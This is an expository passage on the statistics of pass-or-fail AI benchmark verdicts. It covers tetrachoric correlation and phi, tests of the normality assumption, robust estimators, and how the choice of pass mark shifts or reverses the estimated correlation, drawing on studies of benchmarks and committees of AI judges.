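Sharma and colleagues used statistics that don't need a valid matrix and simulated the values they would take if the exam measured a single ability. Subject labels explained 3.5% of the main variation between questions, close to the simulated average of 3.1%. But the median rank correlation between models' accuracies in two subjects was 0.43, compared with about 0.68 in the simulation. So the subjects don't behave like clearly separate abilities, but models' rankings change between subjects more than a single ability can explain.

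In those simulations the same ability lay behind every subject, yet measurement error lowered the correlation to 0.68, so correlations should not be read directly. It is fair to compare 0.43 with 0.68 because the simulated models had the same spread of ability as the real ones. Comparing 0.43 with Epoch's 0.73 makes little sense, since the models cover different ranges and the scores have different amounts of error. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn that data from AI benchmarks often differ from the human test data for which psychologists developed these methods.

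Another use of question-level correlations avoids most of these problems because it needs only their sign. If every question on a benchmark measures the same ability, a stronger model is more likely to answer each one correctly. Two probabilities that both rise with ability can't have a negative covariance across models, and the tetrachoric correlation has the same sign as the covariance. This holds for any pool of models, however their abilities are distributed. A question whose correlations with the others are negative on average is therefore suspicious and may, for example, have a wrong answer key.

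*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* applied this idea, along with two related statistics, to right-or-wrong answers from models on the HELM leaderboard. Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the questions the method flagged. The method would work less well with a narrow pool of models, because the true correlations would be closer to zero and more estimates would be negative by chance. The method can also flag sound questions on a benchmark that measures two conflicting abilities, such as refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

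All the studies in this group had either raw scores or answers to many individual questions. None estimated the correlation between two whole benchmarks from one pass-or-fail verdict per model, so they can't show how accurate such an estimate would be.

### Models that judge the same cases

The most direct measurements of tetrachoric correlations within good and bad cases come from *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026). Li and Hai asked 28 language models to act as judges, approving or rejecting proposals whose correct verdicts were known. Each judge corresponds to a test in a release gate, and each proposal corresponds to a model under test.

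The judges voted on four kinds of proposal: 400 factual claims with evidence for or against them; 400 solutions to school mathematics problems, half with a planted arithmetic error; 357 short programs, 157 of which had a change that made them fail an official test; and 400 answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions. Each judge voted on every proposal once at a temperature of 0, which makes its answers almost deterministic, and three times at 0.7, which lets them vary. This gave 174,384 votes.

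Li and Hai estimated the tetrachoric correlation between each pair of judges separately for good and bad proposals. Pooling the proposals would have been misleading. Two judges who are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors would have a tetrachoric correlation of 0.54 across an equal mix of good and bad proposals, because both respond to the truth.

Pairs of open-weight models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.58 on good proposals and 0.60 on bad ones. Repeated votes by the same model had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, so asking one model three times and taking the majority hardly helped. These averages exclude judges that approved or rejected nearly everything.

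A correlation of 0.6 would greatly reduce the value of a large committee. In a one-factor normal model with identical judges who are each right with probability $p$, the error rate of a majority vote doesn't fall to zero as the committee grows. It approaches

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right).$$

With judges who are right 80% of the time and a correlation of 0.6, this is 14%, compared with 20% for a single judge.

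The correlation can also differ between good and bad cases. Pollanen assumes it is the same for both when proving that a stricter gate always gives higher precision. Li and Hai give an example with nine judges who each approve 75% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones, but whose votes correlate more strongly on the bad ones. A proposal that eight of the nine approve is then more likely to be good than one that all nine approve, because unanimous approval is a typical result of a shared error.

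The choice of pairs affects these averages too. On bad proposals, the average correlation was 0.48 for pairs from the same family and 0.60 for pairs from different families, the reverse of what one would expect. The two sets also differed in size, ability and kind of proposal. After adjusting for ability and kind of proposal, Li and Hai found a difference of −0.06, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.06.

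The set of judge pairs also changed when Li and Hai let 11 of the open-weight judges reason before voting. On faulty programs, the average correlation covered 15 pairs without reasoning and 55 with it, because fewer judges gave the same verdict on almost every program when they reasoned. The average fell by 0.36, which may overstate how much more independent reasoning makes the judges' errors. For the 15 pairs measured both times, it fell by only 0.12, with an interval from a fall of 0.37 to a rise of 0.09.

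In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) deliberately measure something different. They had 38 models answer questions from ten families of benchmarks five times each, and counted how often both models in each of the 703 pairs gave the same wrong answer. They then subtracted the amount expected from the two models' error rates and from how concentrated the other 36 models' wrong answers to each question were. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible excess, the excess was 0.167 for the pairs whose free-form writing was most alike, by a measure based on file compression, and 0.086 for the least alike.

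If the same trap misleads every model, Tieman and Markou's measure would count it little or not at all toward the similarity between any two of them, whereas the tetrachoric correlation would count it in full. Their measure is better for finding models that are unusually alike. But a trap that misleads every model matters as much as any other for estimating how often a whole committee will be wrong.

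Researchers can also control how similar the models are when selecting them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses 114 models, chosen so that no two had right-or-wrong answers with a correlation of 0.8 or more; the highest remaining correlation was 0.78. This is a sensible way to avoid counting near-copies as independent evidence, but the average correlation in that pool would be too low an estimate for a company that uses several versions of one model.

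### Predicting votes and proving normality

Li and Hai tested their correlations by predicting the performance of committees. They estimated everything from the odd-numbered proposals, then predicted how committees of three to nine judges would do on the even-numbered ones under every rule of the form "approve if at least $k$ judges approve". They measured loss as the share of good proposals rejected plus a weight (from 0.25 to 4) times the share of bad proposals accepted.

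| Model of the votes | R² for predicted loss |
|---|---|
| Normal, with a separate correlation for each pair | 0.967 |
| Normal, with one correlation for all pairs | 0.906 |
| Independent votes | 0.840 |

An R² of 1 would mean that every prediction was exact. Some of the high values come from differences that are easy to predict, such as losses being larger when the weight is larger. When Li and Hai looked at one kind of proposal and one weight at a time, the best model's R² ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, with a median of 0.94.

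The correlations also helped in choosing a rule, though less than one might expect from the R². Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing the threshold by assuming independence reduced the loss to 52.50, and using the estimated correlations reduced it further to 50.77. Most of the improvement came from considering how much loss each kind of error causes.

This is good evidence that tetrachoric correlations can help predict joint votes, at least for these judges and for new proposals from the same four benchmarks. It is a stricter test than fitting a two-by-two table, which the normal model always does perfectly. Nine judges' votes can form 512 patterns, which have 511 free probabilities, but the normal model has only 45 parameters (nine approval rates and 36 correlations).

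It is much weaker evidence that normal scores lie behind the votes. Li and Hai compared the normal model with independence, not with other models of dependence. They also had to repair 77% of the correlation matrices for their committees, and about 18% of the estimated correlations were at the limit that the judges' separate approval rates allow. They describe the results as regularised descriptions of this set of judges.

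Some other statistical models would predict exactly the same pass-or-fail results. Suppose each latent score is the sum of a common part and a test-specific part, all drawn independently from one symmetric distribution with mean 0. Any two scores then have a correlation of 0.5. With pass marks at 0, the model being tested passes a test if the common part is greater than the negative of the test-specific part. To pass all $n$ tests, the common part has to be the largest of $n+1$ independent draws from the same distribution, which has probability $1/(n+1)$. This is 1/3 for two tests, as in the running example, and 1/10 for nine.

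The argument does not require the distribution to be normal. For any number of tests, every pattern of passes and fails has the same probability whether the parts are normal, uniform or Laplace. Even an unlimited number of results at these pass marks therefore could not distinguish between the three distributions.

Verdicts on many tests can rule out some alternatives to the normal model. The running example also fits a pool with two equally large classes of model, one passing each test with probability 79% and the other with probability 21%, with independent errors inside each class. This two-class model makes the same predictions as the normal model for any two or three tests. With four tests, it predicts that 19.4% of models pass them all, compared with 20% under the normal model, a difference that would be hard to detect in a sample of 300. With nine tests, it predicts 5.9%, compared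 with 10% under the normal model.

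## Whether the assumption of normal scores can be checked

Yule and Pearson argued about whether it makes sense to assume normal scores behind a table of counts. Muthen and Hofacker (1988), in *Testing the Assumptions Underlying Tetrachoric Correlations*, proposed that researchers test normality as an ordinary hypothesis before they use the correlation. Researchers can't do this with a single two-by-two table, but they can if they have results from a third benchmark test or grades instead of pass-or-fail results. Even then, passing the check is only limited evidence that the scores are normal.

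### Counting parameters

A statistical model can fail a check only if the data contain more free numbers than the model has parameters. A two-by-two table has three free shares and the normal model has three parameters, so the model fits any such table with no empty cell.

With $k$ tests, there are $2^k$ possible patterns of passes and fails, and all but one of their shares are free. The normal model has $k$ thresholds and a correlation for each of the $k(k-1)/2$ pairs. The number of restrictions left to test is

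$$2^k - 1 - k - \frac{k(k-1)}{2}.$$

The number of restrictions that can be checked is zero for two tests, one for three, five for four and 466 for nine. But ten tests have 1,024 possible patterns of passes and failures, so most would not occur in a pool of 300 models, and the usual tests of fit don't work on such sparse data. Muthen and Hofacker therefore take the tests three at a time and check the single restriction in each triple.

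### What a third test can reveal

Suppose the evaluator in the running example adds a third test, also with a median pass mark, and every pair of tests gives the same two-by-two table as before. The three tables imply that 150 models either pass all three tests or fail all three, but the number that pass all three could be anywhere from 50 to 100. Because a normal distribution is symmetric, the normal model predicts an even split, with 75 passing all three and 75 failing all three.

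The check is quite sensitive to an uneven split. It would reject normality at the 5% level if 79 or more of the models, or 71 or fewer, passed all three tests. It would also reject normality in the example from the section on release decisions, where each pair of tests looked independent but a quarter of the models passed all three and none failed all three.

However, every distribution that is symmetric about the pass marks predicts the same even split. The X-shaped example extends to three tests. Each tested model keeps the pattern of verdicts that the normal distribution generates for it, but its three scores all lie the same distance from their pass marks, and that distance is drawn from the positive half of a bell curve. Each score on its own is still normal and the verdicts are unchanged, but the correlation between any two scores is 1/3 instead of 0.5. This works for any number of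 tests with median pass marks. Passing the check therefore shows that normal scores could have produced the verdicts, and rules out some alternatives, but it can't show that the scores are normal.

Muthen and Hofacker argue that when three scores pass a test of joint normality, the result supports normality for each pair among them. They accept that passing the test for every triple can't establish joint normality for more than three scores. They point out that a failure doesn't show which pair isn't normal, or even that any pair isn't, because every pair can be normal even when the three scores aren't jointly normal.

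One of their examples uses Galton's records of whether 5,008 people, and a parent and grandparent of each, had light or dark eyes. The misfit statistic was 11.4, above the 6.6 needed for significance at the 1% level, so the normal model fails. Yet its predictions were off by no more than 27 people in any of the eight cells, which shows that in a sample this large the check can detect errors that hardly matter.

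Their other example has 3,921 answers to six yes-or-no survey questions about when abortion should be legal. Four of the 20 triples failed at the 5% level, and all four included the question about pregnancy after rape. In the triple that fit worst, most of the misfit came from people who opposed abortion even after rape, so Muthen and Hofacker suggest that these people may be a separate group. Estimating the correlations from triples instead of pairs changed them very little, even in the triples that failed. That is mildly reassuring, but both estimates assume normal scores, so they could easily share the same error.

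### Questionnaires with six possible answers

Two variables are enough to test normality if each has more than two grades. With $K$ grades each, their table has $K^2-1$ free shares, and the normal model has $2(K-1)$ thresholds and one correlation. This leaves $K^2-2K$ restrictions per pair. Maydeu-Olivares (2006), in *Limited Information Estimation and Testing of Discretized Multivariate Normal Structural Models*, uses this count in a test that combines the tables for all pairs. Six grades give 24 restrictions per pair, but two grades give none, so this test can't be applied to pass-or-fail results.

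Moss and Grønneberg tested normality on 2,236 complete responses to a personality questionnaire with 25 questions, each with six possible answers from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate". For each of the 300 pairs of questions, they used a parametric bootstrap, which fits the normal model, simulates many new samples from it, and counts how often the simulated samples fit as badly as the real one. The test rejected joint normality at the 5% level for 287 of the 300 pairs. If every pair had been normal, it would have rejected about 15. For 184 pairs, the p-value was zero to within numerical precision.

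This result is a warning for anyone who assumes benchmark scores are normal, but it doesn't show how often that assumption is wrong. The respondents chose labels for themselves, and some may have answered carelessly, so the data weren't computed scores cut into six grades. A benchmark score is usually an average over many tasks, which makes at least its measurement error closer to normal. Rejecting normality also doesn't show how far the estimated correlation is from the true one.

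Researchers used to think this last error was small. Maydeu-Olivares, for example, found the estimates surprisingly robust when the assumed distribution was wrong. Welz and colleagues trace this belief to simulations that used a popular method for generating non-normal scores, which takes jointly normal scores and transforms each one separately. Later work showed that once these scores are cut into grades, they can't be told apart from graded normal scores. The simulations had therefore tested the normal model on data that it fits, much like data from Yule's "strained normal" distributions. Simulations with non-normal scores that this method can't produce found that the errors could be large.

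### Giving less weight to cells that fit badly

Welz and colleagues offer a way to keep the normal model when only part of the data violates it. For each cell in a table of grades, they divide the observed share by the share that the model predicts and subtract 1. A result of 0 is a perfect fit, and a large positive result means that the cell has far more cases than the model predicts. Such cells strongly influence ordinary maximum likelihood estimates. The robust estimator treats a cell as maximum likelihood does up to a result of 0.6, but limits its influence beyond that.

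They tested this on simulated data with five grades on each of two variables and a true correlation of 0.5. In each sample of 1,000 cases, they replaced some of the normal cases with cases from a tight cluster about two standard deviations above average on the first variable and two below on the second. The table gives the average estimates over 1,000 samples.

| Share of cases replaced | Maximum likelihood | Robust estimator |
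|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 1% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 20% | −0.17 | 0.44 |

With ten bad cases in 1,000, the usual 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 53% of the time. The robust estimator also did well in a second simulation with five variables, where the bad cases were scattered over the whole table.

In real data, it is harder to know which cases are bad. Welz and colleagues applied their method to ratings by 725 people of how well the words "envious" and "not envious" described them. Maximum likelihood gave a correlation of −0.62 and the robust estimator gave −0.93. The difference comes from 12 of the 25 cells, which contain about 13% of the respondents. Most of these cells represent people who agreed with both descriptions or with neither. If these people weren't paying attention, −0.93 is the better estimate. But if they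 meant what they said, the estimator has downweighted real evidence that the two answers are not perfect opposites.

*Robust estimation of polyserial correlation coefficients* (Welz, 2026) extends the idea to a continuous score paired with a grade or a verdict. An outsider would have such data if one evaluator published scores and another published only verdicts. A single bad case can make the maximum likelihood estimate arbitrarily wrong, because a continuous score can be arbitrarily extreme. Most benchmarks report percentages, which are bounded, so the danger is smaller for them. Welz's estimator gives less weight to cases that the normal model considers very unlikely, and the weights show which cases these are. When the model is correct, the estimator can achieve more than 98% of the precision of maximum likelihood.

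Both methods are meant for contamination, where most cases come from a normal distribution and the rest come from somewhere else. They aim to estimate the correlation among the normal cases. For benchmarks, the other cases might be a few models that saw one test's answers during training. Neither method is meant for data where the whole distribution is non-normal, for instance because all the scores are bunched near 100%. We then want the correlation across all the models, and there is no normal majority to recover.

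Robust estimation can still help if the distribution is close to normal in the middle and differs mainly in the tails. Welz and colleagues tested it with normal marginal distributions and a Clayton copula, in which low scores are more closely related than high ones. When the true correlation was 0.9, maximum likelihood was noticeably biased and the robust estimator was accurate. When it was 0.3, both had a median error of only about 0.025. If the distribution has some other shape, neither estimator can be expected to do well.

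The robust estimator can't help with a single two-by-two table, because the normal model fits all four cells perfectly and no cell stands out as a poor fit. In the running example, suppose that 15 of the 50 models that passed only the first test did so because its answers had leaked into their training data. Among the other 285 models, the tetrachoric correlation is 0.60. But the published table is the same whether or not there was a leak, and both estimators give 0.50.

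### The shape of benchmark scores

There are good reasons to expect scores that aren't normal. On a four-option multiple-choice exam, models that know nothing all score about 25%, while on an easy exam the best models crowd together just below 100%. The distribution may also have several peaks because many models are similar in size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that size predicts performance so strongly that the abilities researchers extract from benchmark scores often measure little more than size. Developers tend to release models in a few standard sizes, and other people then publish many modified versions of each, so the heights of the peaks would depend on which models were popular.

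Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, tested the shape of scores directly, using the Shapiro–Wilk test on each benchmark:

| Scores | Models | Benchmarks where the test rejected normality |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects in the knowledge exam MMLU | 5,452 | 57 of 57 |
| Tasks for text-embedding models | 263 | 56 of 56 |
| Benchmarks pooled from nine leaderboards | 118 | 60 of 114 |

Some models in the third row lacked scores on some benchmarks, so the test was less likely to detect a departure from normality in that row. The 54 benchmarks that passed may not have normal scores either.

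With thousands of models, even a trivial departure from normality can be statistically significant, so its size matters more. The Shapiro–Wilk statistic $W$ is close to 1 for normal scores. In a large sample it would be about 0.95 for a uniform distribution and 0.82 for an exponential one, which peaks sharply at one end and has a long tail at the other. Smola's median values were 0.84 for the MMLU subjects and 0.89 for the embedding tasks. These are large departures, though $W$ alone doesn't show whether they come from a long tail, several peaks or something else.

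These results are about each benchmark's scores separately. Smola also rejected joint normality for the MMLU subjects and the embedding tasks, but this was inevitable, since scores can't be jointly normal unless each benchmark's scores are normal. The copula could still be normal. If it is, the tetrachoric correlation would be correct for the scores after transforming each benchmark's to follow a normal distribution, but not necessarily for the raw percentages.

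Smola's method, which predicts a model's missing scores from its known ones, doesn't need the scores to be normally distributed. It uses correlations computed from raw scores, and the best linear prediction depends only on the scores' means, variances and correlations. An outsider who has only pass-or-fail results doesn't have those correlations.

### A different distribution for the running example

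To see how much this assumption matters, we can replace the normal copula with a Clayton copula. As Smola remarks, a poor model is likely to do badly on every benchmark. Good models may be more specialised, which is the kind of pattern the Clayton copula describes. In the notation used earlier for copulas, it is

$$C(u,v) = \left(u^{-\theta} + v^{-\theta} - 1\right)^{-1/\theta},$$

where a larger $\theta$ means stronger dependence. In the running example, a third of the models are in the bottom half on both tests. Setting $C(\tfrac12,\tfrac12) = \tfrac13$ gives $\theta = 1$ exactly, and the formula simplifies to $uv/(u+v-uv)$.

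This copula fits the table as well as the normal one does, but it implies a different pattern at the extremes. Of the worst tenth of models on one test, 53% are also in the worst tenth on the other, while the overlap for the best tenth is only 18%. Under the normal copula with a correlation of 0.5, the overlap is 32% at both ends.

The Pearson correlation also depends on the marginal distributions. If both tests have the same marginal distribution $F$, expanding $C(u,v)-uv$ as a geometric series turns Höffding's formula into a sum of squares:

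$$\text{Cov} = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\left(\int F(x)\,[1-F(x)]^n\,dx\right)^2.$$

For an exponential distribution with a tail of low scores, the integral is $1/(n+1)$ and the variance is 1, so the correlation is $\pi^2/6-1$, or 0.64. For a tail of high scores, the integral is $1/(n(n+1))$ and the correlation is $\pi^2/3-3$, or 0.29. Every correlation in the following table is compatible with the running example.

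| Distribution of the scores on each test | Normal copula | Clayton copula |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Uniform | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Exponential, most models near the bottom and a few far ahead | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Exponential, most models near the top and a few far behind | 0.45 | 0.64 |

If the scores on each test are normal, switching to the Clayton copula changes the correlation only from 0.500 to 0.498. Skewed scores with a normal copula lower it by just 0.05. The large errors come from combining skewed scores with the Clayton copula. On an easy benchmark, the weakest models account for most of the variance, and their scores are the most closely related under the Clayton copula. On a hard benchmark, the strongest models account for most of it, and their scores are only loosely related.

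So 0.5 is a good estimate for some non-normal scores and a poor one for others. The table doesn't cover every possibility, and the worst-case bounds are much wider, but it shows that the error can be 0.1 or 0.2 even when the distribution isn't bizarre.

More tests with median pass marks would not help to choose between the two columns. One can generate verdicts from this Clayton copula by drawing one random number for the model and one for each test, all from the same exponential distribution, and letting the model pass each test whose number is below the model's. By the ranking argument from the previous section, every pattern of passes and fails then has the same probability as it does with normal scores.

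At other pass marks, the two distributions predict different results, but only slightly. If 80% of models pass each of three tests and the scores follow this Clayton copula, 7.7% of models fail all three, while a normal distribution fitted to the three pairs of tests predicts 7.8%. In a pool of 300 models, that is a difference of less than one model.

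## How the choice of pass mark changes the answer

In the running example, half of the models pass each test. Real pass marks are often far from the median, because evaluators set them at a level they consider safe or useful, regardless of how many models reach it. Moving the pass mark changes phi even when the latent correlation stays the same. A very hard or very easy mark also makes the tetrachoric correlation less precise. If the scores aren't jointly normal, the tetrachoric correlation depends on the mark too and can change sign.

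### Phi at hard and easy pass marks

Suppose the latent scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5. At median pass marks, phi is 0.33. If the evaluator raises both marks until only 10% of models pass each test, phi falls to 0.25. It falls to 0.12 if only 1% pass each test.

When both tests have the same pass rate, phi can be calculated from the share of models passing the first test that also pass the second. If 10% of models pass each test, this share is 10% when the verdicts are unrelated and 100% when they always agree. With a latent correlation of 0.5, the share is 32%, which is a quarter of the way from 10% to 100%, so phi is 0.25. The overlap shrinks at harder marks because few models are exceptional on both tests.

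Phi is the same when 90% pass as when 10% pass, because the normal distribution is symmetric. So if models improve while the pass marks stay fixed, phi might rise from 0.25 to 0.33 and fall back to 0.25, with no change in how closely the two scores are related.

Different pass rates on the two tests also limit how high phi can go. Suppose 15 of 300 models (5%) pass a hard test and 150 (50%) pass an easier one. Even if all 15 also pass the easier test, which is the strongest possible positive relationship, the results disagree for the 135 models that pass only the easier test.

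To derive the cap, call the smaller pass rate $p_1$ and the larger one $p_2$. The share that passes both tests can't exceed $p_1$. Putting $p_{11} = p_1$ into the formula for phi gives

$$\phi_{\max} = \frac{p_1 - p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}}.$$

For pass rates of 5% and 50%, this is $\sqrt{0.05/0.95}$, or 0.23. The cap is 1 only if the two pass rates are equal.

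There is also a lower limit, because the share that passes both can't be negative. If the two pass rates add up to no more than 100%, the lowest possible phi is

$$\phi_{\min} = -\sqrt{\frac{p_1p_2}{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}}.$$

The table shows both limits and the value of phi when the latent scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5. The last column gives Cole's coefficient, which for positively related verdicts is phi divided by its upper limit.

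| Pass rates | Lowest possible phi | Phi at a latent correlation of 0.5 | Highest possible phi | Cole's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | −1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 10% and 10% | −0.11 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5% and 5% | −0.05 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 5% and 50% | −0.23 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.76 |

If only 5% of models passed each of two safety tests, phi couldn't fall below about −0.05, so the tests would look almost unrelated even if their underlying scores had a strong negative correlation. Cole's coefficient removes the limits on phi, but it depends on the pass marks even more than phi does.

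Pohle and colleagues argue that phi is capped because it measures how close two events are to being the same event, not how strongly they depend on each other. They recommend it for judging a classifier, whose predictions should match the outcomes, so that predicting an event more or less often than it happens is a fault. Passes on two benchmarks with different pass marks need not coincide. Cramér's V, a popular measure of association for tables of counts, has the same problem because it equals the absolute value of phi for a two-by-two table.

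The effect can mislead someone who uses phi to sort tests into groups. Suppose ten tests have latent correlations of 0.5 with each other, but five have a pass rate of 20% and five have a pass rate of 80%. Phi is 0.29 for two tests with the same pass rate and 0.20 for two tests with different pass rates. The tests would appear to form two groups that measure somewhat different abilities, when they differ only in where the evaluator put the pass mark.

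### Why extreme pass marks waste data

If the underlying scores are jointly normal, the tetrachoric correlation corrects for the effect of the pass marks, but it gets less precise as the pass marks move away from the median. This loss of precision is easiest to calculate when the true correlation is close to zero.

The section on normal scores showed that the joint pass rate rises with the correlation at a rate equal to the height of the normal density at the two thresholds. At zero correlation, that height is $\varphi(h)\varphi(k)$, where $\varphi$ is the density of a single standard normal score. So for small correlations,

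$$p_{11} \approx p_1p_2 + \rho\,\varphi(h)\varphi(k), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \hat\rho \approx \frac{\hat p_{11} - \hat p_1\hat p_2}{\varphi(h)\varphi(k)}.$$

The numerator is the covariance of the verdicts in the sample. If the two verdicts are independent, its variance in a large sample is the product of their separate variances divided by the number of models, or $p_1(1-p_1)p_2(1-p_2)/n$. Dividing by the square of the denominator gives the variance of the estimate. When both tests have pass rate $p$ and threshold $z$, it is

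$$\text{Var}(\hat\rho) \approx \frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{\varphi(z)^2}\right]^2.$$

Moving the mark away from the median reduces both $p(1-p)$ and $\varphi(z)^2$, but $\varphi(z)^2$ falls much faster. With the full scores, the variance of the Pearson correlation would be $1/n$ when the true correlation is near zero.

| Data | Variance | Standard error with 20 models | Models needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
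|---|---|---|---|
| Full scores | 1/n | 0.22 | 100 |
| Verdicts, 50% pass | 2.5/n | 0.35 | 250 |
| Verdicts, 20% pass | 4.2/n | 0.46 | 420 |
| Verdicts, 10% pass | 8.5/n | 0.65 | 850 |
| Verdicts, 5% pass | 20/n | 1.00 | 2,000 |

The figures for 20 models overstate what an outsider could learn from hard tests. Suppose that two of the 20 models pass each test. Then zero, one or two models pass both, and the tetrachoric correlation is −1, 0.74 or 1 respectively. If the tests are unrelated, these results have probabilities of 81%, 19% and 0.5%, so the most likely estimate by far is a perfect negative correlation. If one model passes each test, the estimate can only be −1 or 1.

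With median pass marks, 20 models give a crude but usable estimate of the correlation. If ten models pass each test, the estimate is 0 when five pass both, 0.31 when six do and 0.59 when seven do, so one model more or less changes it by about 0.3.

*On the Mean and Variance of the Tetrachoric Correlation Coefficient* (Brown and Benedetti, 1977) compares large-sample formulas like this one with exact calculations. One of its tables has the same proportions as the running example. For 300 cases, the exact standard deviation of the estimate was 0.0739, and the formula gave 0.0740. The two values were still close for 30 cases, at 0.231 and 0.234.

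The formulas did much worse when one cell of the table was nearly empty. In one example, equivalent to pass rates of 2% and 50%, the true correlation was −0.47. With samples of 500 cases, the estimates averaged −0.61, and their typical error was 0.33, twice what the formula predicted.

Brown and Benedetti found that the bias was negligible once every cell had an expected count of at least 5. For two unrelated tests with pass rate $p$, where $p$ is at most one half, the smallest expected count is $np^2$. Meeting their condition therefore takes 20 models at a pass rate of 50%, 500 at 10% and 2,000 at 5%. (They wanted a count of at least 10 before using the standard error for a correlation that isn't zero, unless both marks are at the median.)

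This is why Li and Hai, who estimated correlations between AI judges, left out any judge that approved fewer than 5% or more than 95% of the good or bad proposals. If two judges with unrelated votes each approve 5% of 200 bad proposals, there is a 59% chance that they have no approvals in common, which again gives an estimate of −1. At an approval rate of 1%, the formula gives a standard error of about 1, the difference between no correlation and a perfect one. Some limit is necessary, but the choice of 5% is a matter of judgement because precision falls gradually as approval rates become more extreme.

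An evaluator who wanted to learn the correlation would therefore put both pass marks near the median, though one who wanted to keep bad models from being released might set them elsewhere. With the error rates in Pollanen's example and correlations close to zero, estimating a correlation with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 300 unacceptable models but about 2,000 acceptable ones, because acceptable models rarely fail and their results therefore provide little information about how their failures are related. An evaluator could plan the sample size before running the tests with the simple formula in *Inferential Methods for the Tetrachoric Correlation Coefficient* (2005).

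### When a different mark reverses the sign

If two scores are jointly normal and positively correlated, more models will pass both tests than independence would predict, wherever the pass marks are set. Phi and the tetrachoric correlation will therefore be positive at every pass mark, apart from sampling error. With other distributions, both can be zero or negative at some pass marks even when the scores are positively correlated.

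Take eight models and rank them on the first test from 1 (worst) to 8 (best). On the second test, the same models have the ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 7, 6 and 5. The tests agree completely about the weaker half and put the stronger half in opposite orders. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 20, so the rank correlation is

$$1 - \frac{6\times 20}{8\times(8^2-1)} = 0.76.$$

An outsider who sees only verdicts could get very different impressions from these models:

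| Models that pass each test | Models that pass both | Phi |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.14 |

When the top four models on each test pass it, the same models pass both tests, and the tetrachoric correlation is 1. When only the top two pass, the models ranked 7 and 8 on the first test pass that test, and the models ranked 5 and 6 on the first test pass the second. No model passes both, and the correlation is −1.

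With only eight models, this could easily be chance. If the tests were unrelated, the top two models on one would include neither of the top two on the other 54% of the time. But more data wouldn't remove the problem. In a pool of 8,000 models with the same pattern, the rank correlation would be 0.75 and every model that passed one test at the median would pass the other, yet the top quarters would still have no model in common.

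A pattern like this could arise if weak models do badly at everything while developers of strong models have to trade one quality off against another. A median pass mark would then mostly show the difference between weak and strong models, and a hard one would mostly show the trade-off, so no single pass mark could reveal both. *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* (2020), a review of statistical modelling, makes the same point about splitting any continuous variable in two, which makes it impossible to detect a relationship that isn't a straight line. The review also warns that some analysts wrongly think such a split involves no modelling assumptions.

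The pass mark can matter a great deal even without a reversal. The Clayton copula from the previous section, in which low scores are more closely related than high ones, reproduces the running example at median marks. An evaluator who moved both pass marks in that population would get these results:

| Pass rate on each test | Phi | Tetrachoric correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| 80% | 0.44 | 0.69 |
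| 50% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.22 |

All five rows describe the same scores. If the scores on each test are normally distributed, their Pearson correlation is 0.498, so the median pass marks happen to give almost the right answer and the others don't.

These differences are larger than those Yule found when he cut Pearson's data on eye colour at different places. They are also systematic, so a larger sample wouldn't reduce them. Someone who used a correlation estimated from an easy test to plan a release process with harder pass marks would overestimate how much the tests overlap, or underestimate it if the population had the opposite pattern.

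### Pass marks chosen after seeing the scores

An evaluator who has already seen the scores can choose a pass mark that favors a particular conclusion. Suppose a developer wants to show that its own safety benchmark doesn't simply track a test of general capability, and the scores on the two follow the Clayton pattern. From the same unaltered scores, the developer could report a phi of 0.09 by setting the pass mark on each test so that 10% of models pass, and a critic could report 0.47 by setting it so that 90% pass.

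An evaluator might also bias the result without intending to mislead, by trying several pass marks and keeping the one that gives the clearest result. This favours marks where chance has exaggerated the correlation.

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades, because they often split patients into two groups by a continuous measurement. Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, criticised a method that cancer researchers were using to show that a tumour marker predicts survival. They tried every observed value of the marker as a cutpoint, compared the survival of patients above and below it, and reported the cutpoint with the smallest p-value. If the marker has no relation to survival, this method gives a false positive about 40% of the time, compared with 5% for a single test at the 5% level. Altman calculated that a p-value of 0.002 from this method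 is equivalent to 0.05 from a single test. In one published study of breast cancer, correcting for the choice of cutpoint raised the p-value for one marker from 0.0224 to 0.29 and for another from 0.0028 to 0.06.

A selected cutpoint can also make an association appear to run in the wrong direction. *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma* (2026) tried the method on three groups of brain-tumour patients to demonstrate its effects. In one group of 104 patients, the best cutpoint made high activity of a gene look harmful, with a p-value of 0.0041, or 0.094 after correction. In another group, the best cutpoint made it look protective, though not significantly, even before correction. When the researchers analysed the same measurements as continuous values, they found no association.

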